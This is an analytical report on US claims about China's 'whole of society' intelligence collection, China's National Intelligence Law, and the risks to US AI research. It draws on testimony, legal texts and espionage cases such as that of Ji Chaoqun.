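# China's "whole of society" intelligence collection and the protection of US AI research

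## What "whole of society" means and how it differs from conventional espionage

US officials use the phrase "whole of society" to describe what they say is China's practice of gathering foreign technology through students, engineers, business people, companies and research funders as well as professional spies. The Chinese government has denied spying on Western countries and portrays China as a frequent target of foreign spying. The dispute predates the current boom in artificial intelligence, but AI has made it more important. A few US companies and universities hold knowledge that Chinese developers want, and people with no connection to any intelligence service handle much of it every day.

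The phrase "whole of society" can cover several kinds of collection, and how to protect that knowledge depends a good deal on who is collecting it and on whose orders. An intelligence officer with a paid source inside a laboratory is a familiar problem with familiar remedies. An engineer who copies files hoping to found a company in Shenzhen is a different problem, and a professor who describes unpublished results to a visiting colleague may not be a problem at all.

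### How an intelligence service runs an agent

Conventional espionage needs an officer, who works for an intelligence service, and an agent, who has or can get access to secrets and agrees to hand them over. *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment* (Burkett, 2013), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes the officer's work as a cycle of six stages. The officer first spots a person who might be useful, then assesses what that person has access to and what he or she wants or fears. Next, the officer develops a relationship with the person and then asks him or her to become an agent. If the person accepts, the officer trains and handles the agent, which includes setting tasks, paying, arranging safe ways to meet and evaluating the information the agent provides. Finally, the officer passes the agent to a colleague or breaks off contact.

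CIA officers traditionally sort agents' motives under four headings: money, ideology, compromise (blackmail) and ego. Burkett cites a study of 104 Americans caught spying between 1947 and 1989, most of whom gave money as their only or main reason. He considers the four headings too crude, and he is particularly sceptical of coercion because agents who spy under threat tend to be resentful and do just enough to avoid punishment. The same may be true of Chinese citizens abroad who officials say are under pressure to collect intelligence.

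Chinese services follow the same cycle. Peter Mattis, then an analyst of Chinese intelligence at the Jamestown Foundation, described one case to a congressional commission in *Chinese Human Intelligence Operations against the United States* (2016). Glenn Duffie Shriver, a young American graduate living in China, entered an essay contest on US-China relations that Chinese intelligence used to find people of long-term value. He met a younger case officer several times, and at least one or two others, and took $70,000. He applied twice to the State Department and then to the CIA. The FBI arrested him in 2010 during the CIA application, and he later pleaded guilty. Shriver never had secrets to sell, and his handlers were paying him to get a job that would give him access to some.

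### Wray's testimony and the definition of 2026

The best-known statement of the whole-of-society claim comes from the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Open Hearing* (2018) on worldwide threats, held on 13 February. Senator Marco Rubio asked Christopher Wray, then FBI director, what counter-intelligence risk Chinese students posed, particularly those in advanced science and mathematics programmes. Wray's answer covered professors and scientists as well as students. He said that almost every FBI field office was seeing such "nontraditional collectors" in universities, in small cities as well as large ones and in basically every discipline. He said the bureau was trying to view China as "not just a whole of government threat, but a whole of society threat", and he wanted universities and companies to join in a "whole of society response".

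Wray did not say how many cases there were, what share of students was involved, or who, if anyone, was directing these people. He described the range of people who may collect intelligence, without claiming that everyone in that range does. Some readers thought he was making that broader claim, and a 2018 Business Insider headline reported that he had called all of Chinese society a threat to the United States. The misreading was easy to make because he was answering a question about students of one nationality and did not explain how to tell the collectors from the rest.

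The Chinese government uses nearly the same phrase for a different purpose. When the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence service, opened a social media account in 2023, its first post called for "Whole-of-Society Mobilization" against foreign spies. *Counter-Espionage and State Security* (Greitens, 2025) describes the post as an appeal to citizens to report threats at home. The post is decent evidence that the ministry wants the public's help with security, but it is not evidence of collection abroad. For that, US officials more often cite the legal duty of Chinese citizens to assist intelligence work.

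In April 2026, the counter-intelligence centre at ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, published a more exact definition in a bulletin on non-traditional collectors. The bulletin defines such a collector as someone who acquires intellectual property, proprietary information or sensitive technology in support of a foreign government's goals but has no direct relationship with a foreign intelligence service, "such as receiving tasking, training, or payment". The person may act knowingly or not, and may be a US citizen.

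That wording excludes the large group of civilians whom an intelligence service has recruited. A student who takes money and instructions from an MSS officer, for example, is an amateur in a conventional operation, not a non-traditional collector. "Whole of society" therefore covers both recruited civilians and people who have no handler. Investigators may be able to catch a recruited civilian through his relationship with the officer. People without handlers have no such relationship to find, and often commit no crime until something protected changes hands.

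One passage in the bulletin blurs the line between whole-of-society collection and conventional espionage. It warns that China and Iran "may require, incentivize, or pressure" citizens abroad to report on their research or identify key experts, but it doesn't specify which part of the state applies the pressure. The definition covers people pressured by a ministry or scholarship office, but not those pressured by an intelligence officer. ODNI's three illustrative cases are also narrower than its definition. All three ended in guilty pleas or a guilty verdict, and one concerns Russians buying aviation parts. None involves an unwitting collector, the kind that is hardest to picture and most likely to include innocent people.

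### The Chinese agencies and the figure of 600,000

Handlers, where they exist, usually come from the Ministry of State Security (MSS) or military intelligence. The Chinese government created the MSS in 1983 by merging a Communist Party investigation department with the counter-intelligence arm of the police. Most of its people work in the provinces. Alex Joske, a former analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute who has studied the ministry's records, said in an interview with Kuo (2023), published in *China's State Security Departments and Nationwide System*, that agencies such as the Shanghai and Guangdong bureaus ran most of the foreign operations that have come to light. These bureaus strongly prefer to target foreigners who are visiting China. According to Greitens, reforms in 2016 and 2017 reduced provincial governments' control over the bureaus and strengthened the ministry's.

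The Ministry of Public Security is the national police force. It lost most of its counter-espionage work to the MSS and concentrates on internal security. Military intelligence runs both embassy attachés and secret agents. It has been part of the Joint Staff Department since a reorganisation that began in 2015.

The United Front Work Department, by contrast, is a Communist Party body that builds political influence inside and outside China, including among ethnic Chinese abroad. Mattis considers its role in targeting the US government limited. *China's other semiconductor "spy" story* (Feng and Tatlow, 2026) calls it an "influence and espionage organization" and reports, drawing on documents from Jinan University in Guangzhou, that the party uses united front work to find ethnic Chinese semiconductor experts and win them over. Finding such experts is the first step in recruiting either a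 spy or an employee. Joske gives historical examples of MSS officers who used United Front posts as cover, so contact with the department could be part of either kind of recruitment.

The services also reportedly help companies directly. The Hitavada's *China's spy agency made advanced AI chips priority* (2026) relays a November 2026 New York Times report of an MSS working group under the minister, Chen Yixin, that gathers intelligence on the chip industry and helps Chinese firms acquire and smuggle advanced chips. The Times relied on serving and former security officials from Asia, the United States and Europe. China has rejected the related espionage allegations as "pure fabrication".

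Accounts of this system often cite a figure of 600,000 personnel. It comes from an October 2024 Wall Street Journal article by Max Colchester and Daniel Michaels, which the Greek newspaper To Vima reprinted. They wrote that one European agency thinks China's intelligence-gathering and security operations "might comprise up to 600,000 people". The source is a single unnamed agency, the number is an upper limit, and it includes security work, much of which presumably takes place inside China. Later coverage soon dropped these qualifications. The headline of RBC-Ukraine's *China creates spy army of 600,000 people* (2024) described all of them as spies. In EurAsian Times' *Forget CIA, MI5 Or Mossad*, the analyst Jim Lewis gave the number as one estimate for the MSS alone. By November 2026, The Korea Daily's *China AI Espionage* (2026) said that the MSS, the police ministry and military intelligence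 together deployed "approximately 600,000".

Other estimates do not settle the question. Greitens reports that the historian Calder Walton, relying on an anonymous FBI official, puts the MSS at 800,000. The Wikipedia article *Ministry of State Security (China)* lists that figure alongside one of 110,000, which it credits to Joske. These estimates for a single ministry differ by a factor of about seven, and Joske himself told Kuo that data on the size of these agencies are hard to find. The safest conclusion is that China's security services are very large, but nobody outside knows how large. The estimates also cover only staff, so even an exact count would not show how many students or engineers collect anything for China.

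### From officer to unwitting collaborator

The people whom the phrase covers can be put in order of their distance from the Chinese state, beginning with those closest to it.

- An intelligence officer, often under cover. Joske describes MSS officers who posed as reformist scholars while they cultivated foreign academics and policymakers.
- A recruited agent. Shriver is one example. Larry Wu-Tai Chin, a translator for the US government, is a more successful one: he reported to Chinese intelligence for almost forty years and may have received more than $1 million.
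- A civilian pressed into helping. This may be a traveller whom officials question on returning to China, or a student abroad who fears the consequences of refusing a request.
- A talent-plan applicant. Talent plans are Chinese government programmes that offer money or posts to people who bring expertise to China. One of ODNI's cases is an engineer, a citizen of both countries, who pleaded guilty in 2025 to stealing trade secrets on missile detection from his US employer. He had moved thousands of files to personal devices, and he had applied to talent plans with proposals to develop technology of military use.
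- A self-starting entrepreneur, who takes technology first and looks for a Chinese buyer, investor or employer afterwards.
- An unwitting collaborator, such as an academic whose funder passes the results on without saying so. MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, alleges that this happened to researchers there.

The order reflects only distance from the state. Someone acting on their own initiative who has the right password can do more damage than a state agent who never gets hired. People also move along the scale. For example, an applicant to a talent plan may later attract an intelligence officer's attention.

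Joining a talent plan is not in itself spying. *China's Access to Foreign AI Technology* (Hannas and Chang, 2019), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, counts hundreds of such plans besides the well-known Thousand Talents Plan. Some bring scientists to China for a year or more. Others use a "two bases" arrangement, in which the recruit stays abroad and sends information back. Whether that is lawful depends on what the recruit sends, who owns it and what the recruit has told their employer abroad.

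Self-starters show how a state can get results without giving orders. In *A Guide to Chinese Intelligence Operations*, Mattis (2015) writes that Beijing has in effect created market incentives for economic espionage in the sectors it considers strategic. His example is Hanjuan Jin, a Motorola employee whom US officers stopped at the airport with company material that he values at several hundred million dollars. In his account, she meant either to start her own business or to improve her standing at a Chinese telecommunications firm that also sold to the military, so she need not have been told what to take.

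Conventional espionage differs from collection without a handler in most of the ways that matter to a defender. Recruited civilians fall under conventional espionage, although they are often less polished than the term implies.

| | Conventional espionage | Collection without a handler |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the target | The officer, from the service's list of needs | The collector, or an employer, with an eye to published state priorities |
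| Motive | Money, ideology, blackmail, ego | Career, business, a grant, patriotism, pressure; none if unwitting |
| Training | Some, in secret meetings and communication | None in secrecy, often a great deal in the subject |
| Deniability for the state | Good until the agent talks or the officer is exposed | Very good, as there may be no order to expose |
| Volume | Limited by the number of officers | Potentially large, with much duplication |
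| Quality of the take | Can reach guarded secrets on request | Uneven, but high where an expert has access |
| Traces | Payments, contacts, travel, messages | Copied files, undisclosed contracts, applications, new companies |

Two of these contrasts are weaker than they look. Professional services can also approach people in large numbers, since they can now look for potential recruits online. Colchester and Michaels reported that, according to MI5, Chinese agents have approached more than 20,000 people in Britain on the networking site LinkedIn since 2022. Collectors without a handler can also obtain useful information. Mattis points out that many collectors of technology are scientists and engineers "who know exactly what they want to collect and why", while a trained officer without a physics degree may not know.

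The last row causes the most trouble in practice. Chinese officers tend to stay in China, so US investigators often see only the agent and do not learn of the professional relationship unless that agent cooperates after arrest. A recruited civilian can therefore look exactly like somebody acting alone. An investigator who expects a hidden officer can also infer one in a case that has none. Missing evidence of a handler does not show whether there was one, and the "whole of society" claim is broad enough to fit the case either way.

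### The "thousand grains of sand"

Long before Wray, US counter-intelligence officers expressed a version of this idea in a parable that Mattis quotes. If a beach were the target, the Russians would land frogmen from a submarine at night to collect a few buckets of sand, and the Americans would study it by satellite. The Chinese would send a thousand tourists to pick up one grain each, and would end up knowing more about the sand than anyone else. The story dates from the 1980s, when the FBI noticed large numbers of Chinese nationals gathering seemingly random information without much direction. Chinese officials approached many of them after they went home.

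Mattis (2012), in *Beyond Spy vs. Spy*, identifies four tenets in the theory that grew out of the parable and rejects them all. The tenets are that Chinese intelligence concentrates on ethnic Chinese as sources, relies on amateurs instead of officers, avoids the tradecraft that Western services use, and seeks large amounts of low-grade information. Chinese writers define intelligence much as Americans do, as knowledge that helps someone make a decision. In the cases that investigators have tied to the Chinese services, professional officers ran paid sources, most of whom knew what they were doing. One such source was Tai-Shen Kuo, a Louisiana furniture salesman whom Chinese military intelligence recruited in the 1990s. He had no secrets of his own, so his handlers encouraged him to cultivate people in the Defense Department. He brought in two, one of whom, Gregg Bergersen, handed over classified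 information on arms sales, believing it was going to Taiwan.

Mattis gives two reasons why many of China's known agents have been ethnically Chinese. Chinese services ran most known operations from inside China and needed sources who could travel there without attracting attention, so the number of ethnic Chinese among their agents owes more to opportunity than to intent. Many of their targets, such as Taiwan and dissident groups abroad, are also ethnically Chinese. For other targets they recruited other people, including Shriver and the French diplomat Bernard Boursicot. Recent European cases fit this pattern. In *China expands its spy networks across the European Union and beyond*, Peregil and de Miguel (2026) count at least 30 people uncovered in two years as working for Beijing. One of them is Jian G., a German citizen and assistant to a member of the European Parliament. A Dresden court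 sentenced him to four years and nine months for spying.

In practice, he argues, the theory misleads defenders. Analysts who classify the MSS, a state-owned company and a thieving entrepreneur all as "Chinese intelligence" make the term "almost meaningless" and can no longer rank them by danger. Officers who expect amateurs may miss the professionals. The grains of sand theory also leads defenders to focus on individuals as possible collectors rather than on the organisations that do the recruiting.

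Mattis's argument is convincing, but his evidence is limited to cases that investigators have linked to the intelligence services. He sets aside crimes by private Chinese citizens and firms, so his sample is bound to show professional espionage. It establishes that the services are competent, but not that they do most of the collecting, and he does not think they do. In 2016 he testified that the largest part of China's effort to acquire foreign science and technology lies outside the services, in a specialised bureaucracy that catalogues and distributes technical information. Wray and Mattis can therefore both be right about the facts. They disagree about whether a single label is useful, and Mattis has the better case because the 2026 definition makes the distinction he had been asking for, between collectors with a handler and those without.

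### Transfer that is not espionage

Hannas and Chang write that hacking and industrial espionage may play a part in bringing AI technology to China, but they judge that the main practices "are not illegal". They sort the channels into legal, illegal and extralegal groups. The legal group includes enrolment at US universities, joint research, conferences, venture capital and the purchase of companies. The illegal group includes hacking, breach of contract and the use of insiders, people whose jobs give them authorised access to what they take. The extralegal group consists of technology transfer centres, recruiting websites, professional associations and similar bodies. Their dealings normally escape outside scrutiny, so nobody can tell whether a given transfer broke the law.

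Public documents show how an instruction to concentrate on a technology passes from the State Council, China's cabinet, through the ministries to recruitment calls, conference programmes and the minutes of associations abroad. But open sources rarely connect the collection of a particular item with an office that asked for it, and Hannas and Chang describe much of the network as disorganised and duplicative, mostly the product of ad hoc initiatives. The system is closer to an economy in which the government announces what it will pay for than to one in which it assigns each person something to collect.

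Hannas and Chang's judgement on legality should be treated with caution. Their study relies on Chinese open sources, which are much more likely to advertise a talent plan than a theft. It is also seven years old. The United States has since restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and the leading AI companies publish less of their work than they used to, so there is less to learn by reading it. Even so, court cases cannot refute the judgement, because legal transfers do not end up in court. If it is even roughly right, prosecution cannot stop most transfers. The five remedies Hannas and Chang propose include better data on transfers and easier immigration for people with AI skills, but no new criminal penalties.

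### What there is to take in AI research

The kind of collector that matters most depends on what is being collected. The most valuable single target is a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. They fit on ordinary storage devices, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying for the research and computing that produced it. But frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable models, keep their best weights on guarded systems. Stealing them takes an insider with the right access or a skilled intrusion, which favours a professional intelligence service.

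Training methods are harder to steal in full than a model's weights. They include how developers choose and clean data, the order of the training stages, the code that keeps a long run stable, and records of failed experiments, which can save a rival months of repeating them. Some of this is published, some is in internal documents, and the rest is in researchers' working habits. A competitor that stole the weights would have the current model but little of the knowledge needed to build the next one.

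The designs of chips and data centres are a third target. A large model needs thousands of processors working together, and the arrangement of hardware and software that makes this efficient is valuable. An employee can copy the design documents in an afternoon, and US prosecutors built their case against the former Google engineer Linwei Ding on files of this kind. Finished chips are also a target, but smuggling them involves shipping and front companies. Any customer with an account can collect a model's outputs and use them to train another model, a technique known as distillation. Anthropic alleges that three Chinese AI companies sent more than 16 million queries to its Claude chatbot for this purpose, according to the Korea Daily.

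Researchers also carry knowledge in their heads, such as which ideas are promising, how to diagnose a failing run, and whom to ask. China's 2017 national AI plan puts great weight on this knowledge. Hannas and Chang quote its call to bring in top AI talent from around the world, if necessary through "flexible introduction", meaning projects and consultancy instead of a permanent move. They argue that because algorithms are abstract, China gains most from contact with new work before it becomes a product. A researcher can take such knowledge to a new job without triggering a security alert. The law protects an employer's trade secrets, but it does not generally stop people from using skill and experience gained at work, and a lab that tried to prevent this would have trouble hiring.

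## China's National Intelligence Law and what it asks of citizens

The National Intelligence Law is the usual legal basis for the claim that any Chinese citizen might have to spy. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, passed it on 27 June 2017, and it took effect the next day. It was China's first public law on its intelligence agencies. An April 2018 amendment, part of a batch covering six laws, seems to have changed only the list of departments that must help resettle people who have worked for the agencies. *中華人民共和国国家情報法* (2026), a translation that Japan's trade promotion body, JETRO, updated in March 2026, lists no later amendment.

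### The text of the law

The National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国国家情报法* (2017) has 32 articles. Article 7, the best known, obliges "any organisation or citizen" to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep any secrets of that work they learn. Under Article 14, agencies lawfully carrying out intelligence work may call on organisations and citizens for "necessary" support, assistance and cooperation. These agencies are the state security organs, the intelligence arms of the police, and military intelligence. The Chinese verb for "call on", *yaoqiu*, can mean to request or to require, so "may ask for" and "may demand" are both defensible translations.

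Translation has confused the argument elsewhere too. Article 10 allows the intelligence agencies to work at home and abroad "in accordance with the law", but one English version, the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), is a machine translation that drops those words. In an exchange on openparliament.ca, a Canadian member of parliament quoted a version with the same omission to a committee as proof that the law compels "all Chinese nationals, at home and abroad" to collaborate with the state on request. The missing words may not restrain anybody in practice, but much of the dispute is about whether they do.

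Article 8 requires intelligence work to follow the law, respect human rights and protect the lawful interests of individuals and organisations. Other articles forbid officers to exceed their powers or leak trade secrets, and allow anyone to report abuses without retaliation. These protections do little for a citizen who wants to refuse a request. Murray Scot Tanner (2017) observes in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* that the law provides no way to halt an improper demand or to sue over one, and that complainants may have to go to the agencies themselves. The United States can also compel cooperation in some circumstances, but recipients there, unlike those in China, can realistically ask a judge to block a demand, and companies and foundations have challenged government demands for intelligence information in federal court.

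Under the law, the state may reward people who make major contributions to intelligence work, and it must protect or rescue collaborators and their close relatives if the work puts them in danger. It also promises to resettle people who need it and to compensate them for injury or lost property. Article 12, which gets much less attention than Article 7, allows the agencies to "establish cooperative relations" with individuals and organisations and entrust work to them. This provision best fits the recruitment of a civilian, and its wording suggests a voluntary arrangement.

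Article 28 sets penalties for obstructing intelligence work. The intelligence agency may recommend that an employer discipline the offender, or the security organs or police may issue a warning or detain the person for up to 15 days. If the obstruction amounts to a crime, the offender is prosecuted. Leaking state secrets connected with intelligence work carries the same penalties. No article sets a penalty for simply declining to help. But, as Tanner notes, the law does not define obstruction or distinguish it from a failure to assist, so an official could try to punish a refusal as obstruction.

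### What the neighbouring laws add

The Counter-Espionage Law of 2014 replaced the 1993 State Security Law, according to the US Congressional-Executive Commission on China's page *State Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015). The 2014 law is mainly about catching spies. Citizens who discover espionage must report it, and people whom investigators ask for evidence may not refuse to give it, according to the legal website China Justice Observer (2020). In 2023 the legislature widened the definition of espionage beyond state secrets and intelligence to include any documents, data or other items related to national security interests. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2023) warned that this could cover ordinary business activities.

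The National Security Law of 2015 has a broader scope and is relevant to Article 7 of the 2017 law, though it is little known abroad. Article 77, in DigiChina's translation, *National Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015), requires citizens and organisations to provide "necessary support and assistance" to the state security, police and military bodies, the same bodies that the 2017 law empowers. Article 13 makes people legally liable if they fail to perform their national security duties, but leaves the penalty to other laws.

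A duty to help the security services already existed two years before the Intelligence Law. The 2017 law added an explicit duty to help with *intelligence* work, which the agencies may carry out abroad. This addition is meaningful, but smaller than the law's reputation suggests. The 2015 law might even be more useful for legally threatening a citizen who refuses to help, since it mentions failure to perform a duty and the Intelligence Law does not.

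### The argument over Article 7

Tanner, an American specialist in Chinese law enforcement, published his analysis three weeks after the law passed, with the subtitle "From Defense to Offense". He thought early press coverage had focused on the wrong provisions. The powers to enter restricted premises, inspect files and requisition vehicles were alarming but mostly not new, and he was more troubled by the change in what citizens owed the state. The Counter-Espionage Law obliged them to help stop foreign spies, whereas the Intelligence Law obliged them to help China's own services gather information. The drafters had also left "intelligence" undefined and tied it to Xi Jinping's concept of comprehensive national security, which covers economic and technological matters as well as military ones.

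The strongest versions of this reading go well beyond Tanner's. The Cipher Brief's *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion piece, opens by asserting that the party announced in 2017 that it would compel citizens and companies "to steal secrets from the rest of the world". No article of the law mentions stealing. Tanner wrote of "signs" that the drafters were trying to shift the balance, and was mainly concerned with people and firms operating inside China. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center was similarly careful in 2023, warning that China's laws "may" compel Chinese staff of US companies in China to assist intelligence efforts.

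Jeremy Daum, a research fellow at Yale's Paul Tsai China Center, responded to the alarmed reading in a 2024 essay for China Law Translate, *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, And Why it Doesn't Matter*. He thinks it "far from clear" that the drafters meant Article 7 to require active participation in gathering information. The article has no enforcement mechanism of its own, since penalties apply only to obstruction. The duty also applies only "in accordance with law", so other statutes, such as the one protecting personal information, could limit it. He takes the meaning of intelligence work from Article 11, which describes information about foreign-backed conduct that endangers China's security and that the authorities want to stop or punish. On that reading, the citizen's duty is mostly to help against foreign spies.

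Daum's argument about Article 11 is the weakest part of his case. That article does describe defensive work, but under Article 2 the agencies are also meant to supply information for major national decisions, as foreign intelligence services everywhere do, and the law also covers military intelligence. Tanner is therefore more persuasive on what the duty can cover, but Daum is more persuasive on how much it matters, partly because he accepts that Chinese citizens would find it hard to resist a direct request from the security services, whatever the statute provides.

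Other analyses reach much the same view. *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, published by Canada's intelligence service, concluded that the law "codifies existing practice" while adding some new principles. In *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief for Sweden's national centre on China, Hanna Carlsson (2025) argues that basic power relations and custom make refusal difficult, and that the law makes no practical difference to Chinese citizens. If so, repealing it would barely change the agencies' hold over people in China. *China's National Security Laws*, by the US research organisation CNA, describes the security laws as justifying a range of possible actions. That is probably the right way to think about Article 7, which gives an officer a law to cite when making a request he could have made anyway.

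A May 2017 draft of the law listed enterprises and social groups among those who had to help, but the final text refers only to organisations. Tanner sees this as a softening that the drafters had to accept. Carlsson thinks they chose the general word deliberately, so that no kind of organisation would fall outside it. The wording is consistent with both explanations. Tanner expected implementing rules to clarify the main terms, but warned that officials might keep the rules secret.

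Beijing presents its security legislation as defensive. The Ministry of State Security's April 2025 post *反间防谍,针对谁?* ("Counterespionage Efforts: Targeting Whom?"), published in Chinese and English, describes the ministry's approach as "active defense" against a very small number of people who harm China's security. It accuses critics of deliberately misreading the law. But the post is about the Counter-Espionage Law and does not address what citizens must do under the Intelligence Law. Gu Bin, of Beijing Foreign Studies University, made the defensive argument about Article 7 of the Intelligence Law in the Financial Times, writing that it "does not authorize pre-emptive spying". His reading is hard to reconcile with Article 2, or with the ministry's known operations abroad.

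### Citizens abroad

Article 7 does not limit the duty to people living in China. Carlsson concludes that it applies to citizens overseas, and the Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling reached the same conclusion in 2019. The firm cautioned that it had read the law literally, in English, and had not applied Chinese methods of interpretation. There is more disagreement about companies. Mannheimer Swartling thought that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies "could be subject" to the law. The Chinese law firm Zhong Lun concluded that the law did not apply to Huawei's subsidiaries and employees outside China. Huawei, a telecommunications company with an obvious interest in that conclusion, had submitted Zhong Lun's opinion to answer foreign concerns.

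For people abroad, whether China can enforce the duty matters more than whether it applies to them. Chinese police cannot lawfully detain a graduate student in Massachusetts for 15 days. Of the penalties in Article 28, only the recommendation that an employer impose discipline could easily reach someone abroad, and it might worry a visiting scholar on leave from a Chinese university. Otherwise, enforcement depends on what the person still has in China or hopes to return to.

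Carlsson plausibly argues that family ties and property in China are the main sources of leverage, but she cites no case in which officials used either to force someone abroad to collect information. She does cite the bookseller Gui Minhai, a Swedish citizen who, Chinese authorities maintain, has resumed his Chinese nationality. His case has nothing to do with technology, but it is good evidence that Beijing may still claim jurisdiction over a former citizen.

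The argument that China uses passports, careers and funding as leverage relies on inference. A Chinese citizen abroad needs a consulate to renew a passport, a scientist who plans to return needs a job offer from a Chinese institution, and a student on a state scholarship needs the payments to continue. Officials could exploit any of these needs, but the needs alone are not evidence that an official has made a threat, much less that a threat led to the theft of a file. The 2026 US counter-intelligence bulletin also groups requirements, incentives and pressure together, although a scholarship's reporting requirement is much easier to document than a threat to someone's parents.

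The shortage of documented coercion is not very reassuring. People who gave in to a threat have committed an offence or at least embarrassed themselves, and people who refused may still have relatives to protect, so neither group has much reason to talk. Some defendants in US cases have said that they could not refuse, but often while hoping for a lighter sentence. In Burkett's view, coerced agents make poor ones, so a service that can offer money or a good job has reasons to try those first. Even accurate records might therefore contain few threats.

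### The ministry's call to mobilise society

The Ministry of State Security made its 2023 appeal to society in its first post on WeChat, China's main messaging platform. The ministry wrote that countering espionage required "the extensive participation of the people" as well as specialised agencies, as translated in Bloomberg's *China's Spy Agency Takes to WeChat in Espionage Crackdown* (2023). Reuters' *China wants to mobilise entire nation in counter-espionage* (2023) reported that the ministry wanted it to become "normal" for ordinary people to take part, and that it proposed reporting channels and rewards. Two days later the ministry issued detailed instructions on how to report a suspected spy, according to *Chinese Ministry of State Security unveils channel to report espionage activities* (2023) in the state-run newspaper Global Times.

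Subsequent posts had the same purpose. Jamestown Foundation's *MSS WeChat Sets the Tone for the National Security State* reviewed the account's first 45 posts, from its launch at the end of July until late September 2023. Most warned the Chinese public about foreign, especially American, espionage. They covered school lessons on national security and ways to protect a phone from hackers, and several announced the capture of alleged foreign agents. A few celebrated the party's own spies, and in one video the narrator volunteers to serve the cause of national security. Those might help the ministry recruit, but the review describes no post asking readers to gather technology overseas.

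The campaign predates 2023. An earlier version of the Counter-Espionage Law, the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国反间谍法* (2014), already instructed security organs to mobilise the people to prevent espionage. A year later the state security bureau in Jilin province launched a national hotline, 12339, for reporting suspects, according to Global Voices' *A National Hotline Encourages Chinese to Report Suspected Spies* (2015). The ministry has since added a website and, in January 2024, a comic series for young people, Greitens writes. These efforts are part of an old Communist Party practice called the mass line, in which officials enlist the public in work that specialists would otherwise do alone.

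Some English-language coverage reversed the meaning of the ministry's post, which was an appeal to report spies in China. The Daily Caller News Foundation's headline, *Chinese Spy Agency Calls On Society To Help With Espionage Work*, omitted the prefix "counter" and so made the appeal read like an order to spy, even though the article quotes the ministry calling espionage "criminal conduct".

The US phrase and the Chinese slogan therefore resemble each other mostly by coincidence. Daum used the English phrase in its defensive sense in Hong Kong Free Press' *China's sweeping new anti-espionage law comes into effect* (2023), where he described the revised Counter-Espionage Law as a "whole-of-society approach" to anything that might threaten national security. The ministry's campaign shows that the party-state expects citizens to deal with the security services routinely, and somebody used to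 reporting to them at home may find a request abroad less strange. The campaign could also hinder intelligence collection. Daum expected the 2023 law to have a "chilling effect" on Chinese citizens who have contact with foreigners, and the legal channels of technology transfer depend on those contacts.

### From a legal duty to one person's conduct

Article 7 is decent evidence that the Chinese authorities regard help with intelligence work as something citizens owe them, and the rest of the law gives officers plenty of authority to ask for it. That authority matters most where officers can also enforce the request. Tanner quotes a company cybersecurity specialist who feared that officers could come to a firm's Beijing office, show their badges and demand technical cooperation. An American company with staff or servers in China should plan for that possibility without assuming that any of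 its employees is disloyal.

The same article is almost useless as evidence about one employee in California, because the duty applies equally to an engineer who is copying files for a rival and to a colleague who has never heard from an intelligence officer. Useful evidence would be specific to the person, such as a payment, an undisclosed contract or contact with an officer. Treating the statute as a substitute for such evidence also creates mistrust between foreigners and their Chinese partners. Tanner foresaw this in 2017, when he wrote that China's security laws seemed calculated to create such mistrust. The Cipher Brief article reports that foreign targets of Chinese espionage did respond to the law by scrutinising Chinese citizens and companies in general.

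A person's nationality is a poor guide to how vulnerable they are to Chinese pressure. Glenn Duffie Shriver, an American, owed China no duty under Article 7 when he took money from its intelligence officers. Carlsson warns that lacking Chinese citizenship may not protect people who have family or property in China. A naturalised American with elderly parents there may be easier to threaten than a Chinese citizen whose whole family has emigrated.

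## A student and a resident recruited by state security

Federal prosecutors had evidence that the MSS recruited Ji Chaoqun, an engineering student in Chicago, and Yuance Chen, a Chinese citizen who had settled in Oregon. Both were civilians who took instructions from MSS officers. They had no secrets of their own to hand over and stole no technology. The MSS used them mostly to find and describe other people.

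### Ji Chaoqun's eight reports

In *Criminal Complaint* (2018), FBI special agent Andrew McKay reconstructed Ji's recruitment from messages in an MSS officer's iCloud account and from Ji's recorded conversations with an undercover agent. His affidavit gives only the government's side, but a jury later convicted Ji on the main charges.

Ji told the undercover agent that he had met his first MSS officer at a recruitment fair while studying in China. The recruiters there said they were hiring for a "confidential unit" and explained little more. A second officer, based in Beijing, often had dinner with him and told him about three communist agents who had infiltrated the rival Nationalist party in the 1920s. In August 2013 Ji moved to Chicago on a student visa to take a master's degree in electrical engineering. When he went home that December, the Beijing officer told a colleague in Nanjing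 which train Ji would be on. The colleague asked to be introduced to Ji as a professor at the city's aeronautics university.

The colleague was Xu Yanjun, a deputy division director in the ministry's Jiangsu provincial department, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National Sentenced to Eight Years for Acting within the United States*. After a second meeting, probably in a hotel room, he told Ji to mail him a used train ticket, apparently so that he could claim the cost. The address he gave weakened his cover, because public websites list it as the department's.

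Xu asked Ji to buy background reports on certain people from American websites. Ji bought them in August 2015 from Intelius, Instant Checkmate and Spokeo, which sell such reports to any consumer in the United States. He emailed eight of the reports to Xu under the subject line "Midterm test questions". Ji said he spent about $700 and got back about $1,000. The officers had told him that paying from China was inconvenient, which is plausible, since Spokeo accepts only US cards and Intelius blocks visitors from China. McKay thought that Xu also wanted to avoid leaving a trail and to test Ji.

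All eight people were naturalised US citizens born in China or Taiwan, according to the affidavit. They worked in, or had recently retired from, science and technology, several of them in aerospace, and at least seven had worked for defence contractors with security clearance. The Department of Justice later wrote that the targets included "Chinese nationals", which does not match the affidavit. Prosecutors did not accuse any of the eight of wrongdoing or say that the MSS had recruited them.

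Xu sought aerospace and satellite technology and needed somebody with access to it. McKay describes emails in which the user of Xu's account directed an engineer at a major US aircraft-engine supplier to provide technical information without the company's permission. An Ohio court sentenced Xu to 20 years for conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage and trade secret theft. Ji played a peripheral role in helping Xu.

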